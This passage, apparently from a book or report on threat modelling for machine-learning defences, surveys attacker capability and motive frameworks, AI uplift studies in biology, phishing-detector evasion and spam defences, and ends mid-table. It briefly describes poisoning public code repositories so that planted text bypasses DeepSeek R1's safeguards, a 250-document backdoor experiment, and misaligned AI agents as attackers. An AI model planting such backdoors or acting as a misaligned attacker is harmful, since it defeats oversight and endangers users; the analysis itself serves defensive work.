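RAND also connected its levels to particular defences. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. The experts helped to score, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each one is for attackers at each level. A protective measure belongs to the lowest security level at which the attack it blocks scores above 1. The experts agreed much more about levels 1 to 3 than about levels 4 and 5, where most of the evidence is secret.

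A single scale can put very different attackers at the same level. Level 3 includes both a gang of ten professional hackers and a disgruntled employee. RAND grouped them because robust protection against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. Budgets also make state attackers look weaker than they are. If a weakness in a web browser costs $500,000 to find and a state uses it in 100 operations, the cost is only $5,000 per operation, so an operation with a budget far below $500,000 can still use it.

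*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to a different target, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. Its experts judged several attacks feasible even for level 1 attackers, including using exposed passwords and tricking staff. These attacks mostly succeed because of defenders' mistakes, so grading attackers' skill does little to narrow down who might try them.

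Some poisoning attacks also take few resources. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a security researcher who, working alone, placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users could then use the planted text to get past the model's safety measures. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. One person could write that many documents in a few days. An attacker who ranks near the bottom in ability to steal a model may therefore still be able to poison one, so analysts need to grade ability separately for each attack on their list.

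### What AI assistance adds

The taxonomy defines domain knowledge as what an attacker knows without help from AI. A language model lets a person in a low tier do some of the tasks that used to require a higher tier, but by this definition the person stays in the low tier. Researchers have tried to measure how many of these tasks a model makes possible.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without a science background worked on written questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only ordinary internet search. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience typically did one long coding task each, in one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

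The headline result, that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The internet-only novices got about 5% right, so their odds were 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%, close to the study's estimate of just over 17%. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with language models, and novices using them still got more than four out of five answers wrong.

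Novices using language models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. In a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with language models, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

Language models on their own often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models averaged 49% and the assisted novices 25%. An attacker who copied the model's answers might have done better than one who tried to improve on them. About 90% of participants with language models showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, although this doesn't show that every safeguard failed.

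The assisted novices did no better on one long virology task (53% against 58%). Everyone attempting it had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the advantage. If so, language models helped mainly by finding the right information, and they are less useful to an attacker who already has it.

Written answers also differ from practical laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that model the process of producing a virus. One group had internet access, and the other also had leading language models with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with language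 models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Too few people finished for the trial to detect a moderate effect, but other measures favoured the group with language models. This group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be zero or much larger than the estimate. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

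The literature on weapons programmes offers a likely reason for the gap between the two studies. It distinguishes knowledge that people can write down from tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained by doing something repeatedly. The taxonomy's knowledge tiers include both, but a language model probably supplies much more of the kind that can be written down.

Most attacks on machine-learning defences involve no laboratory work. Someone trying to get a phishing page past a detector works entirely on a computer, so language models may help them more than they helped the laboratory novices, though neither study tested this. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that AI models succeed more often at cyberattack tasks when they can process more text, which costs money, so an unskilled attacker with a few thousand dollars can buy some of the missing ability.

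Both biology studies used models from 2025. The models available at the end of 2026 are much more capable, so both studies probably understate the help an attacker could get now. An analyst can allow for this by recording two tiers for each attribute, one for the attacker alone and one for the attacker with current AI tools, and revising the second whenever the tools improve.

Some attackers may be AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne name misaligned AI agents as one of four kinds of attacker, alongside states, insiders and terrorist organisations. The scales above are not much use for AI agents, because they measure organisation in terms of people, and an agent may be able to run many copies of itself.

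### How developers describe the attackers they worry about

Developers of the most capable AI models publish safety policies in which they promise extra safeguards once a model could help someone cause severe harm. James Zhang collected every description of an attacker, for weapons and for cyberattacks, from the policies of twelve developers as they stood on 21 April 2026.

Magic, an AI company, came closest to a full profile in its July 2024 policy, which described a talented attacker at the level of a computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. On the six-attribute scale, three months is in the fourth tier for time, and $1 million is on the border between the third and fourth tiers for money. Amazon described someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. Microsoft tied expertise in weapons to a PhD, but for cyberattacks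 it mentioned only "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" actors and defined neither. Anthropic described attackers for weapons but not for cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker.

Developers revise these policies often (Anthropic and Meta had both issued new versions earlier that April), so some of the wording may have changed since. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly not published descriptions, even though they have the least control over their models after release.

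These gaps make test results hard to compare. Developers usually want to know how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do, and the answer depends on which attacker they assume. In the virology test, assisted novices scored 27.7%, which was more than five times the score of novices using the internet but only about a quarter higher than the score of experts. A developer worried about novices would call this a large increase in risk, while one who compared the score with what experts can already do might call the increase from the same model small.

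An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at some harmful task 2% of the time, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who tries five times has a 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10% chance of at least one success, and one who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance. Testers can't choose which figure to report until they decide how much time and money the attacker has.

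Something similar happened with ratings of companies' environmental and social records. A comparison of six rating agencies found that their scores correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, and that 38% of the disagreement arose because the agencies had chosen to rate different things.

James Zhang proposes that developers state all six attributes in their policies before testing starts, and that each published evaluation explain how the test matched them. An outside body would check this and keep a public register of the profiles. Developers could still focus on different attackers, but the differences would be public. This seems worth doing whether or not these particular tiers are kept, since readers learn more from even a rough profile than from the phrase "low-skilled".

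### Adapting the profile to fraud and spam

The taxonomy has little track record. James Zhang checked it against a published list of 13 conditions for a good taxonomy and judged that it met them all. He reports no trial in which separate analysts graded the same attacker, or in which a profile helped predict an attacker's behaviour. RAND's levels are cruder but have been used more. Google DeepMind's safety policy, for instance, refers to level 3 in its discussion of who might steal a model.

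James Zhang also deliberately limited it to capacities that would help someone cause harm with AI, which leaves out motive. Two attackers with identical profiles might therefore behave differently. For example, one who wants money might give up after a bad week, while one who wants revenge might keep going.

The tiers also suit spam filters and fraud detectors poorly, because they were designed for weapons and major cyberattacks, and most everyday attackers will fall into the lowest ones. A bulk fraudster and an attacker who wants the finance director's password may both work alone, use resources that anyone can get and spend a few thousand dollars. They would then share a tier on organisation, infrastructure and money, even though a phishing detector's operator needs different defences against them.

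The operator could keep the six attributes and change what they measure:

- **Money** should include the cost of one attempt. If it costs five cents to publish a phishing page, $500 buys 10,000 of them, and a defence that raises the cost to 50 cents cuts that to 1,000.
- **Infrastructure** should count accounts, domains and hijacked computers. Whether the fraudster owns or rents them matters less than how quickly they can replace the ones the operator blocks.
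- **Time** needs two entries, since a single page may last only a few hours while the fraud business behind it runs for years and learns from each campaign.
- **Knowledge** should separate knowing how to commit the fraud from knowing how the detector works. An experienced fraudster may know nothing about machine learning.
- **Organisation** should cover bought-in help, such as ready-made phishing kits, as well as the number of people in the group.

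Operators can fill in several of these entries from their own records, such as how many new domains appear after a block and how soon. They can therefore replace borrowed capability tiers with ones based on those records, and check every few months whether attackers' capabilities have changed. Few developers have comparable records for people who might one day build a weapon.

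## Finding out what attackers want

An attacker who could break a defence may have no reason to try, so an analyst also has to ask about motive. Motive affects which target an attacker picks, how long they keep trying after a failure, how much risk of punishment they accept, and how much they will spend before giving up.

If each attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p, and brings in v when it succeeds, an attacker who cares only about money should stop once p falls below c/v. Suppose a bulk fraudster pays five cents to publish a phishing page and earns an average of $4 from each page the detector misses. The fraudster should stop when the miss rate drops below 0.05/4, or 1.25%. An attacker who wants the finance director's password might spend $10 on each attempt and expect to make $50,000 from a success. That attacker should continue until the chance of success falls below 10/50,000,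 or one in 5,000. With these invented figures, cutting the miss rate from 2% to 1% could end the bulk business but leave the targeted attack very profitable.

The fraudster may leave well before the profit reaches zero. At a 2% miss rate, 10,000 pages cost $500 and bring in $800, a profit of $300. If the same work aimed at another company's customers would make a $200 profit, the fraudster should switch once the miss rate falls below 1.75%, the rate at which the profit here is also $200. Criminologists call this displacement. An operator can't predict it from the fraudster's abilities, which don't change.

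The risk of punishment also counts against an attack, by an amount that depends on who the attacker is and where they live. Someone who wants revenge on one company is harder to fit into the calculation, because v can't be expressed as an amount of money and no other target would do.

### Naming the motives

Besides its levels of skill, STIX 2.1 has a list of ten motives:

- accidental (harm without hostile intent)
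- coercion (somebody forces the attacker to act)
- dominance (a wish to assert superiority)
- ideology
- notoriety
- organisational gain (an advantage over a competitor or a rival military)
- personal gain (money)
- personal satisfaction (curiosity, thrills)
- revenge
- unpredictable (no identifiable reason)

An analyst can record an attacker's primary and secondary motives, as well as the personal motives of an individual inside a group. This is useful because a programmer on a state's hacking team may only want a salary. The "accidental" motive matters for defences that learn from their users, since people who mistakenly report honest pages as phishing can damage the training data. But the list of motives doesn't describe how someone with each motive is likely to behave.

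Banerjee and Aarne go further in their threat model for tampering with advanced AI models by considering each attacker's motive together with that attacker's constraints and what the attacker would lose if discovered.

| Attacker | Motive | Main constraint | Consequence of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | geopolitical competition, intelligence, sabotage | very little on budget | diplomatic costs, possible sanctions |
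| Insider | ideology, recruitment by a foreign service, personal grievance | the individual's own access and expertise | criminal prosecution |
| Misaligned AI system | goals that emerged in training | the environment it runs in | retraining, modification or decommissioning |
| Terrorist group | political agenda, military advantage | small budget, little expertise | military retaliation, criminal prosecution |

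They judge states the most likely to attempt such an attack, and insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. They add that even states have a limited stock of undisclosed software weaknesses and may not want to waste one on a minor target.

The table omits ordinary criminals because Banerjee and Aarne argue that tampering with a model earns little compared with ransomware or selling stolen model weights. They consider a criminal who buys shares and then biases a model that investors rely on to favour them, but they think the profit is too uncertain to justify the effort. This seems reasonable for the largest AI models. Copying the list for a fraud detector would be a serious mistake, though, because an attacker who poisons one profits from each fraudulent payment it lets through. The likelihoods are also the two researchers' own judgements and are not based on incident counts.

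### Writing the offence down as a script

Several of the methods criminologists use to study why people offend and what deters them transfer to machine-learning defences. One is the crime script, which Derek Cornish introduced in 1994. He adapted it from research on how people remember everyday routines, such as entering a restaurant, ordering, eating and paying. A crime script lists the steps of an offence in order, from preparation to getting away. The analyst builds it from case files, interviews or investigators' knowledge, and uses it to identify what the offender needs at each step and where somebody could interfere.

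Cornish and Ronald Clarke also developed the rational choice perspective on crime. They assumed that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, though with little time and incomplete information, and that the choices differ from one offence to another. An analyst who knows which options offenders saw and which they took can predict which change would deter them. However, almost any choice looks rational afterwards if the analyst is free to imagine a hidden reward. Situational crime prevention puts this work into practice by changing the setting rather than the offender's character. It raises the effort or risk, reduces the reward, or removes provocations or excuses. This requires a detailed description of one type of offence, and a measure that works against that type may do nothing against a similar one.

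The table is a simple script for making money from a phishing page, at the level of business steps.

| Step | What the fraudster does | What the fraudster needs | Who could interfere, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | picks a company to imitate and customers to deceive | an idea of which accounts are worth having | the imitated company, by warning its customers |
| Equip | buys or rents a page, a web address and hosting | money and suppliers | hosting firms, by refusing known customers |
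| Check | finds out whether the detector blocks the page | a way to see verdicts | the detector's operator, by limiting or delaying verdicts |
| Deliver | gets the link in front of people | a channel for messages | email and phone companies, by filtering |
| Collect | receives passwords | a page that stays up long enough | the operator, by blocking faster |
| Cash in | sells the passwords or moves money out of the accounts | buyers, or people who will receive stolen money | banks, by freezing transfers |
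| Close | drops the page and repeats what worked | a memory of past campaigns | the operator, by changing the defence between campaigns |

The learned model matters directly at only two or three of the seven steps, and the script differs by motive. A bulk fraudster can skip the checking step but must cash in. An attacker who wants the finance director's password needs the checking step, and may use the password for something other than transferring money.

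Criminals often cash in through money mules, people who pass stolen funds through their own bank accounts for a commission. In her doctoral thesis, *Modelling Digital Banking Attackers*, Moeckel (2020) writes that sources regularly suggest a commission of 5%. If the bulk fraudster's $4 is what remains after that commission, each successful page brings in about $4.21 before it. If banks froze mule accounts so quickly that mules demanded 45%, the fraudster would keep about $2.32, and the break-even miss rate would rise to about 2.2%. The campaign would then lose money against an unchanged detector that misses 2% of pages.

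A script's quality depends on the cases it is based on, which are mostly offences that somebody noticed. Attackers also change their methods, so a script needs a date and regular revision. Each variant of an offence needs its own script, which quickly becomes a lot of work.

### Case files, interrogations and forums

Moeckel's thesis identifies seven types of attacker from public records alone. She selected 327 items on crime against digital banking, mostly news articles and police reports from 2010 onwards. They came from weekly briefings by a British Computer Society group (127 items), the Cambridge Computer Crime Database (90), the FBI's list of most-wanted cybercriminals (32), and VERIS, an open database of security incidents (78). She labelled the passages line by line and grouped the labels into categories, using grounded theory, a method that develops categories from the material instead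 of starting from a hypothesis.

| Type | Main motives | Support in the cases |
|---|---|---|
| System challengers | fun, bragging rights, the challenge of breaking in | few examples of well-meaning hackers |
| Supporters, such as money mules | money, making ends meet | over 100 passages |
| Insiders | money, occasionally retaliation | few cases of sabotage |
| Ideologists | a cause, rarely status | some also wanted money |
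| Officials (states and their agencies) | ideology, cyber warfare | very few, so several entries are assumptions |
| Professionals in large groups | money | over 200 passages on their methods, another 200 on their roles |
| Professionals alone or in small groups | money | about 100 passages |

Money accounts for a larger share of the motives in Moeckel's list than in the general lists of hacker types she compared, which give more room to challenge and ideology, so an operator who uses a general list may prepare for the wrong mix of attackers. Moeckel's first version had an eighth type, people who use ready-made attack kits, but she dropped it because kit users also turned up among the gangs and the insiders. Using a kit is a method that people with quite different motives can share.

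In these cases, many offenders saw cybercrime as a low-risk way to earn a lot, and some advertised their services on social media. Others were programmers in places with few legal jobs. Insiders with little skill were at much greater risk of being caught because they couldn't hide their actions. One criminal gave himself away by connecting to his network of hijacked computers directly from home.

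Moeckel found only two explanations in the records for why attackers chose their targets, that the target was attractive and that an opportunity arose. Neither would help an operator predict who will be attacked next. Journalists and police write much more about losses and methods than about reasons. The Cambridge database includes a case only after an arrest, charge or prosecution, so it omits attackers who have faced none of these. This may be why states barely appear.

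Researchers who want to know why attackers act have to get closer to them. Moeckel describes several studies that did. Leukfeldt and Kleemans analysed 112 interrogations of money mules from Dutch criminal investigations, and 30 of the mules said they had thought their actions were legitimate. Suspects under interrogation have a reason to say so, and Moeckel concludes that most mules know what they are doing. Leukfeldt also used police files and interviews with investigators to divide the criminal networks behind online banking fraud into core members, enablers (such as malware suppliers and corrupt bank employees) and mules. Fieldwork by Lusthaus and Varese in Romania found cybercriminals who knew each other personally, lived near each other and divided the work strictly.

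Interviews and interrogations can supply motives in the offender's own words, and they show who trusts whom. An arrest may do more harm to a gang whose members all come from one town than to a fraudster who hires strangers online. But the people who talk have usually been caught by the police, and they may excuse themselves or misremember. Investigators mainly know the kinds of case their force chooses to pursue.

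Criminal forums let researchers read what attackers write to each other. Mikhaylov and Frank read hacker forums where users discussed students, drug addicts, homeless people and the elderly as ideal recruits for mule work. An operator could look there for the price of phishing kits, or for complaints that a detector has become harder to beat, which would be rare direct evidence that a defence is working. But forum users also boast, lie and cheat each other, and the most capable groups may not need to post where researchers can read.

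### Attacker personas

Software designers often invent a typical user with a name, a job and a goal, so that a team can ask what that person would do. An attacker persona is an invented attacker used in the same way. Moeckel turned her types into seven personas: Bruno, who leads a gang; Victor, a cyber thief; Allie, an informant inside a bank; Chris, a young thrill seeker; Az, a hacktivist; Kev, a money mule; and Scott, a security researcher. Bruno, Victor and Allie are the primary personas, because defences against those three should stop most attacks. The other four mainly serve to check that assumption.

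Moeckel gave each persona a profile card and a story. The case files contained few personal details, so she combined fragments from different offenders, such as one man's love of fishing and another's arrest at Nice airport, and invented details where necessary. These details make the stories vivid, but they are not evidence of how a persona such as Bruno would react to a new defence, so a team can't use them to argue that "Bruno wouldn't do that".

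She then sent a questionnaire to more than 1,000 people in financial services. Eighty-five took part, and 62 reached the last set of questions.

- Fifty-seven of 64 found the personas credible.
- Only 16 of 64 said that the personas matched attackers their own organisation had met. Another 21 disagreed and 27 took no position.
- Thirty-five of 64 saw practical value in the method for their organisation or job.
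- Fifty-two of 62 thought that personas would be useful for training or raising awareness.

One respondent found the Russian mastermind clichéd, and another complained that the cast was largely white and male. A third objected that what matters is what criminals do and how to stop it, not what sort of people they are. Practitioners also corrected mistakes. In an early draft, Kev opened an account at a new bank after his old bank closed his, but a reader pointed out that banks share the details of confirmed fraudsters. The best argument for personas is probably that people with relevant knowledge will read a story and object to it. The survey measured whether practitioners liked and believed the personas, but not whether teams that use them choose better defences.

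For the last part of the thesis, Moeckel interviewed 12 senior staff in security, fraud and risk at one financial institution between August 2018 and May 2019. The staff found thinking about attackers useful for planning strategy but much less useful for listing specific threats. One risk manager told her, "we don't care about who they are, but care about their tools/techniques". When they did model attackers, they preferred groups to individuals. Some of their scenarios were based on the past conduct of real groups, which were given neutral labels. One of these groups was Lazarus, which is believed to have taken $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

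Two of the 12 raised determination, which most published lists of attacker types leave out. They wanted to know who was behind an attack so they could judge how far the attacker would go. An organisation that faced a state might decide to limit the damage and keep basic services running, since it could not expect the state to give up. A fraud strategy manager said he had no time to think about attackers in his daily work. All 12 worked for one institution, and about 20 other institutions had turned Moeckel down or not responded unless she already knew someone there, so their views may not be typical.

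### Harm by people with ordinary access

Most of these methods start from offenders who break into something. Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025), in *Threat Me Right*, start from people who already have access, such as an abusive partner in a shared home. Their framework, HARMS, has five headings:

- harassment, or causing distress through the system
- access and infiltration, or gaining or extending access
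- restrictions, or reducing what another legitimate user can do
- manipulation and tampering, or controlling other people, for instance by blackmail or false evidence
- surveillance, or watching people without their knowledge

One example is a smart speaker with a voice assistant. Someone in the house can make it read hateful messages aloud or set alarms for the middle of the night. Spoken commands run under the owner's account, so anyone in the room can send messages or buy things. The person who sets up the speaker can register another adult as a child and impose parental controls. An abuser can delete appointments to make the owner miss meetings and doubt their own memory. Many speakers also let one user listen in on a room without anybody there answering the call. None of this takes technical skill, and the speaker works as designed throughout.

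Turk and colleagues then analysed the same speaker with STRIDE, an older checklist that runs from spoofing to elevation of privilege. This turned up more technical attacks, such as giving voice commands with a laser from outside the house, disconnecting the mute button or installing fake firmware. An attacker could also train the speaker's voice recognition, its learned component, on their own voice and so lock the owner out. STRIDE had no category for harassment, and HARMS had none for repudiation (denying an action afterwards). In *Human HARMS*, a shorter account, Turk, Talas and Hutchings recommend using several methods together and warn that one attack can fall under several headings. For example, publishing someone's private details online is both surveillance and harassment.

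The HARMS researchers tested only one kind of device and carried out both analyses themselves, and their STRIDE analysis also found eavesdropping and lockouts. An independent analyst might find a smaller gap between the two methods. Still, the HARMS questions are quick to ask, and they apply to machine-learning defences that rely on users' reports. Someone with a grudge against a small shop could repeatedly report its login page as phishing until the detector blocks it, using an ordinary account and the report button as the operator intended. An analyst who uses STRIDE might class this as denial of service, but only after thinking of the shop owner as someone the system can harm. An analyst who asks the HARMS question of whether one user can restrict another would find the attack directly. Motive also affects the remedy. A small fee for each report would deter a fraudster much more readily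 than an angry former partner, so the operator would do better to have a person look at any site that draws many reports from a few accounts.

### What defenders believe about attackers

An analyst's beliefs determine which motives go into the threat model. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people who built machine-learning products at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. The interviewers asked them to draw their systems and mark possible attacks. Five didn't mention attacks on the learned model until the interviewers raised the subject.

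Seven of the 15 participants doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability. One, who worked in medicine, couldn't see what anyone would achieve by fooling the model. Four placed the responsibility elsewhere, for instance with the client or another team. By contrast, the participants took ordinary security threats such as password theft and break-ins for granted. They also mixed up ordinary security with attacks on machine learning. When the interviewers asked about evasion, one participant began to talk about who held the cryptographic keys, although an attacker who only sends inputs needs no key.

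The doubters may have been right about their own products. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that harmful attacks on learned models might still have been rare. But a participant from a cybersecurity company had seen many cases of common criminals exploiting gaps in the AI or the surrounding processes to commit semi-automated fraud, probably without having heard of adversarial machine learning. A company that isn't looking for such fraud could easily record it as ordinary losses. Failing to think of a motive is also weak evidence when the speaker has never studied offenders. Banerjee and Aarne left criminals out as well, but they gave a reason that readers can check and dispute. Operators should do the same for every attacker their threat models omit.

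Security training may make people more alert to these threats. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and tested whether their backgrounds were associated with concern about attacks on machine learning. Security education (p = 0.017) and security work (p = 0.035) were associated with concern at the usual 0.05 threshold, but machine-learning education (p = 0.101) and work (p = 0.056) were not. These results fit the interviews, but the evidence is weak. With only 12 people, a single answer could account for the gap between 0.035 and 0.056. The study also ran six tests, and a standard correction for multiple tests would lower the threshold to about 0.008. Only one result, for privacy, would meet it, and the paper's table and text disagree about whether that result concerned education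 or work.

Some of the concern may also be misplaced. Of eight respondents who had worked with neural networks, five thought poisoning best described how someone would attack one, and two chose altered inputs. But in the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, far more systems gave outsiders the access needed for black-box evasion than the access needed to plant a backdoor through the training data.

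We learn less about attackers from the academic half of the study than the study's title suggests. Fifteen students, most of them specialists in information security, tried two exercises, one of which asked them to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it misclassified orders for the bakery's best-selling cookie. Afterwards, more of them agreed that machine learning and security are connected. The students and the professionals answered different questions, so the study can't show whether industry or academia has the more accurate view.

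### Whether to model intent at all

Some security engineers would leave attackers' motives out of a threat model. They argue that intent is hidden and can change suddenly, whereas skills and equipment take time to build and leave more traces. Analysts who guess at intent may also guess wrongly and leave a gap open because they think no one would exploit it. A defence that stops everyone with a given set of abilities works regardless of their motives. Adam Shostack, the author of a standard textbook on threat modelling, recommends starting from the software because he thinks focusing on attackers gives analysts too little structure.

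That last point holds when the operator can afford such a defence. If signing the training data costs little, the operator should sign it without first working out who might want to alter it. The argument fails when the operator has to choose between defences. A state's hackers could attack almost any company, so ranking attackers by ability puts them at the top for every company and doesn't help a small online shop judge whether to expect them. The operator also can't predict from ability where a bulk fraudster will go after a detector improves, because that depends on what the fraudster could earn elsewhere.

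Attackers reveal some of their intent through their behaviour. The operator of a phishing detector can see whether someone tests pages in private, imitates one company or fifty, and comes back after a block. An attacker who returns 40 times to the same target is probably not comparing it with easier ones. Such signs can mislead, and a careful attacker could fake them, so an analyst should record a motive as a probability and revise it as evidence accumulates. Adversarial risk analysis does this formally, with the defender assigning probabilities to the attacker's aims and beliefs.

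People who disagree about whether to consider attackers' motives mostly have different decisions in mind. Deciding whether a weakness exists requires knowing only what attackers can access and do. A guess about motive shouldn't be enough to strike a weakness off the list, especially if it is easy to fix. Deciding which of 30 weaknesses to fix this year requires estimating who would use each one and what they would gain. An operator who refuses to make that estimate is in effect assuming that all attackers want everything equally.

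## How real attackers behave, and when to assume the worst case

Researchers who test machine-learning defences often assume an expert attacker who knows the model in detail, but the attackers that companies catch mostly use cheap, familiar methods. An operator who prepares only for experts may pay for protection against attacks that never come. However, records of caught attackers may leave out the most successful ones, so preparing only for familiar methods could leave the operator exposed.

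Much of the disagreement concerns gradients. An attacker can use the gradient of a model's score to calculate which small changes to an input would move that score the most. Calculating the gradient exactly requires the model's parameters, but attackers can also estimate it from queries or use a similar model of their own. In research papers, adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, are usually calculated from gradients.

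### What confused a phishing detector

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

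The researchers then obtained logs from a security company's commercial phishing detector, which relies on several image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among pages imitating the 40 most popular targets, it was uncertain about 9,174 and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers independently looked through the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after seeing about 4,600 pages. The rest were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

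The 100 candidates contained simple changes to a page's appearance, sometimes several on one page. None of these changes required computing a gradient, and phishers have used many of them for decades.

This is good evidence that simple methods are enough to confuse a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses more elaborate ones. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that only the attacker could say for certain how a page was made. In their 2023 slides, they answer the question in their title with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample is also small. If 2% of such pages came from gradient methods, a random sample of 100 would contain none 13% of the time.

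A bigger problem is that analysts saw only the pages the detector was uncertain about. They never saw pages it confidently judged harmless, and a skilled attacker would aim to produce such pages.

Researchers have since run phishing detectors on large numbers of real pages and reported similar results. Some detectors did much worse than they had on curated test sets, and attackers again often relied on simple methods.

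Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a public exchange from July 2022 in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why he should prioritise adversarial examples when many attacks of more common kinds already got through. He bet that if someone used the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours. Battista Biggio, a leading researcher on such attacks, replied that his work was meant to make attacks harder and to show that models don't learn what people expect them to. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two had different attackers in mind. Berlin was worried about attacks in bulk, whereas many research papers deal with a subtle attacker who may need to succeed only once.

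### Counting queries and counting labour

Research papers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries. The 2021 MLSEC contest, which industry practitioners organised, shows how misleading this can be. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter them, without changing how the pages looked to a user, until seven detectors each scored them below 0.1. They could see the scores and submit as often as they liked. If contestants tied on successes, the one with fewer queries ranked higher. Four teams achieved the maximum of 70 successes (ten pages against seven detectors).

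| Place | Queries | Day of last submission | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 | two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, using their expertise |
| 2nd | 343 | 41 | expertise |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 | one person, using expertise |
| 4th | 9,982 | 42 | probably automated |

The winners needed 47% fewer queries than the third-placed contestant, but they may have spent more time. Two people working over 42 days could have spent up to 84 person-days, compared with at most 12 for the third-placed contestant. Nobody recorded hours worked, and the winners made their first submission only on day 31, so the real gap in working time may have been smaller. The fourth-placed team used by far the most queries and may have done the least work.

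Contestants also reacted to each other. From day 12 everyone could see that the score to beat was 608 queries, and the two leading teams then used little more than half as many. The winners said they had considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but decided against it when they saw how few the leader had used. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt some of this account because the dates don't fit. Still, the results suggest that attackers use less of whatever the defender limits, so an operator who caps queries may face attackers who spend more time on each one.

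The contest had no victims or police, and its entrants were mostly security enthusiasts. Its results therefore show what skilled people can do when they try, but are little evidence of what a fraudster would bother to do.

The malware contest at MLSEC a year earlier shows the difference between a typical attacker and the best one. The winning defence, which included a layer designed for attackers who query the detector and adjust, stopped 77% of the submitted malware. Yet the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector, including the winning defence, with a simple, known technique. An operator who tested that defence against the average contestant would have been fairly satisfied with it, but would have rejected it after testing against the best.

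Few researchers estimate the cost of attacks in a way that would help an operator. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 about attacks on learned models or defences against them. Of these, 63% tested on images and 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. About a fifth tested a real system. More than a quarter didn't mention cost, and most of the others measured it in queries or lost performance. Only three gave a cost in money, for equipment or query fees, and none counted human effort. Two of those three put the query fees at a few dollars, far less than several weeks of a specialist's time would cost.

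### A defence with four layers

Research papers on spam often assume that the attacker submits content to a single classifier, sees the verdict and tries again. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe a system that works quite differently. A spammer on Facebook has to get through four layers:

- **Automation:** is a program performing this action? This layer stops attackers who query the system repeatedly over a short time.
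- **Access:** did this account get its permission to post legitimately? Most abuse comes from fake or hacked accounts.
- **Activity:** does the account behave like an ordinary user, for example in how fast it acts and whom it contacts?
- **Application:** is the content itself forbidden, such as nudity or hate speech? The deep-learning models that researchers usually attack are found here.

The layers share information. If the access layer rates an account as slightly suspicious, the activity layer may allow it fewer actions. Another component then chooses the response, such as a ban, a test to prove that the user is human, or waiting. Spammers who fail usually can't tell which layer stopped them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Some layers use hand-written rules as well as learned models.

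One of the paper's reviewers objected that a spammer who uploads one picture looks like millions of ordinary users. Apruzzese and colleagues replied that a single spam post earns very little, so professional spammers have to post in bulk, which makes them conspicuous. Patient spammers who imitate ordinary users will be rare, and the activity layer can miss them without much harm. That reasoning doesn't cover targeted attackers, who may need only one post.

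Attackers who use simple methods may also have the means for better ones. *Facebook Immune System*, an earlier paper by Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes the attackers as well funded, with full-time skilled staff and access to worldwide networks of hijacked computers. Such attackers may use simple methods because those still work, and could switch when they stop working.

### Publicised attacks, looked at again

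Many incidents in the press and in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue sound more alarming. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, re-examined eight supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from ATLAS. For each, they asked whether there was an easier route to the same goal, whether the attack would satisfy a real attacker, whether ordinary security measures would have prevented it, and whether anyone had carried it out maliciously.

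| Case | Who was behind it | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
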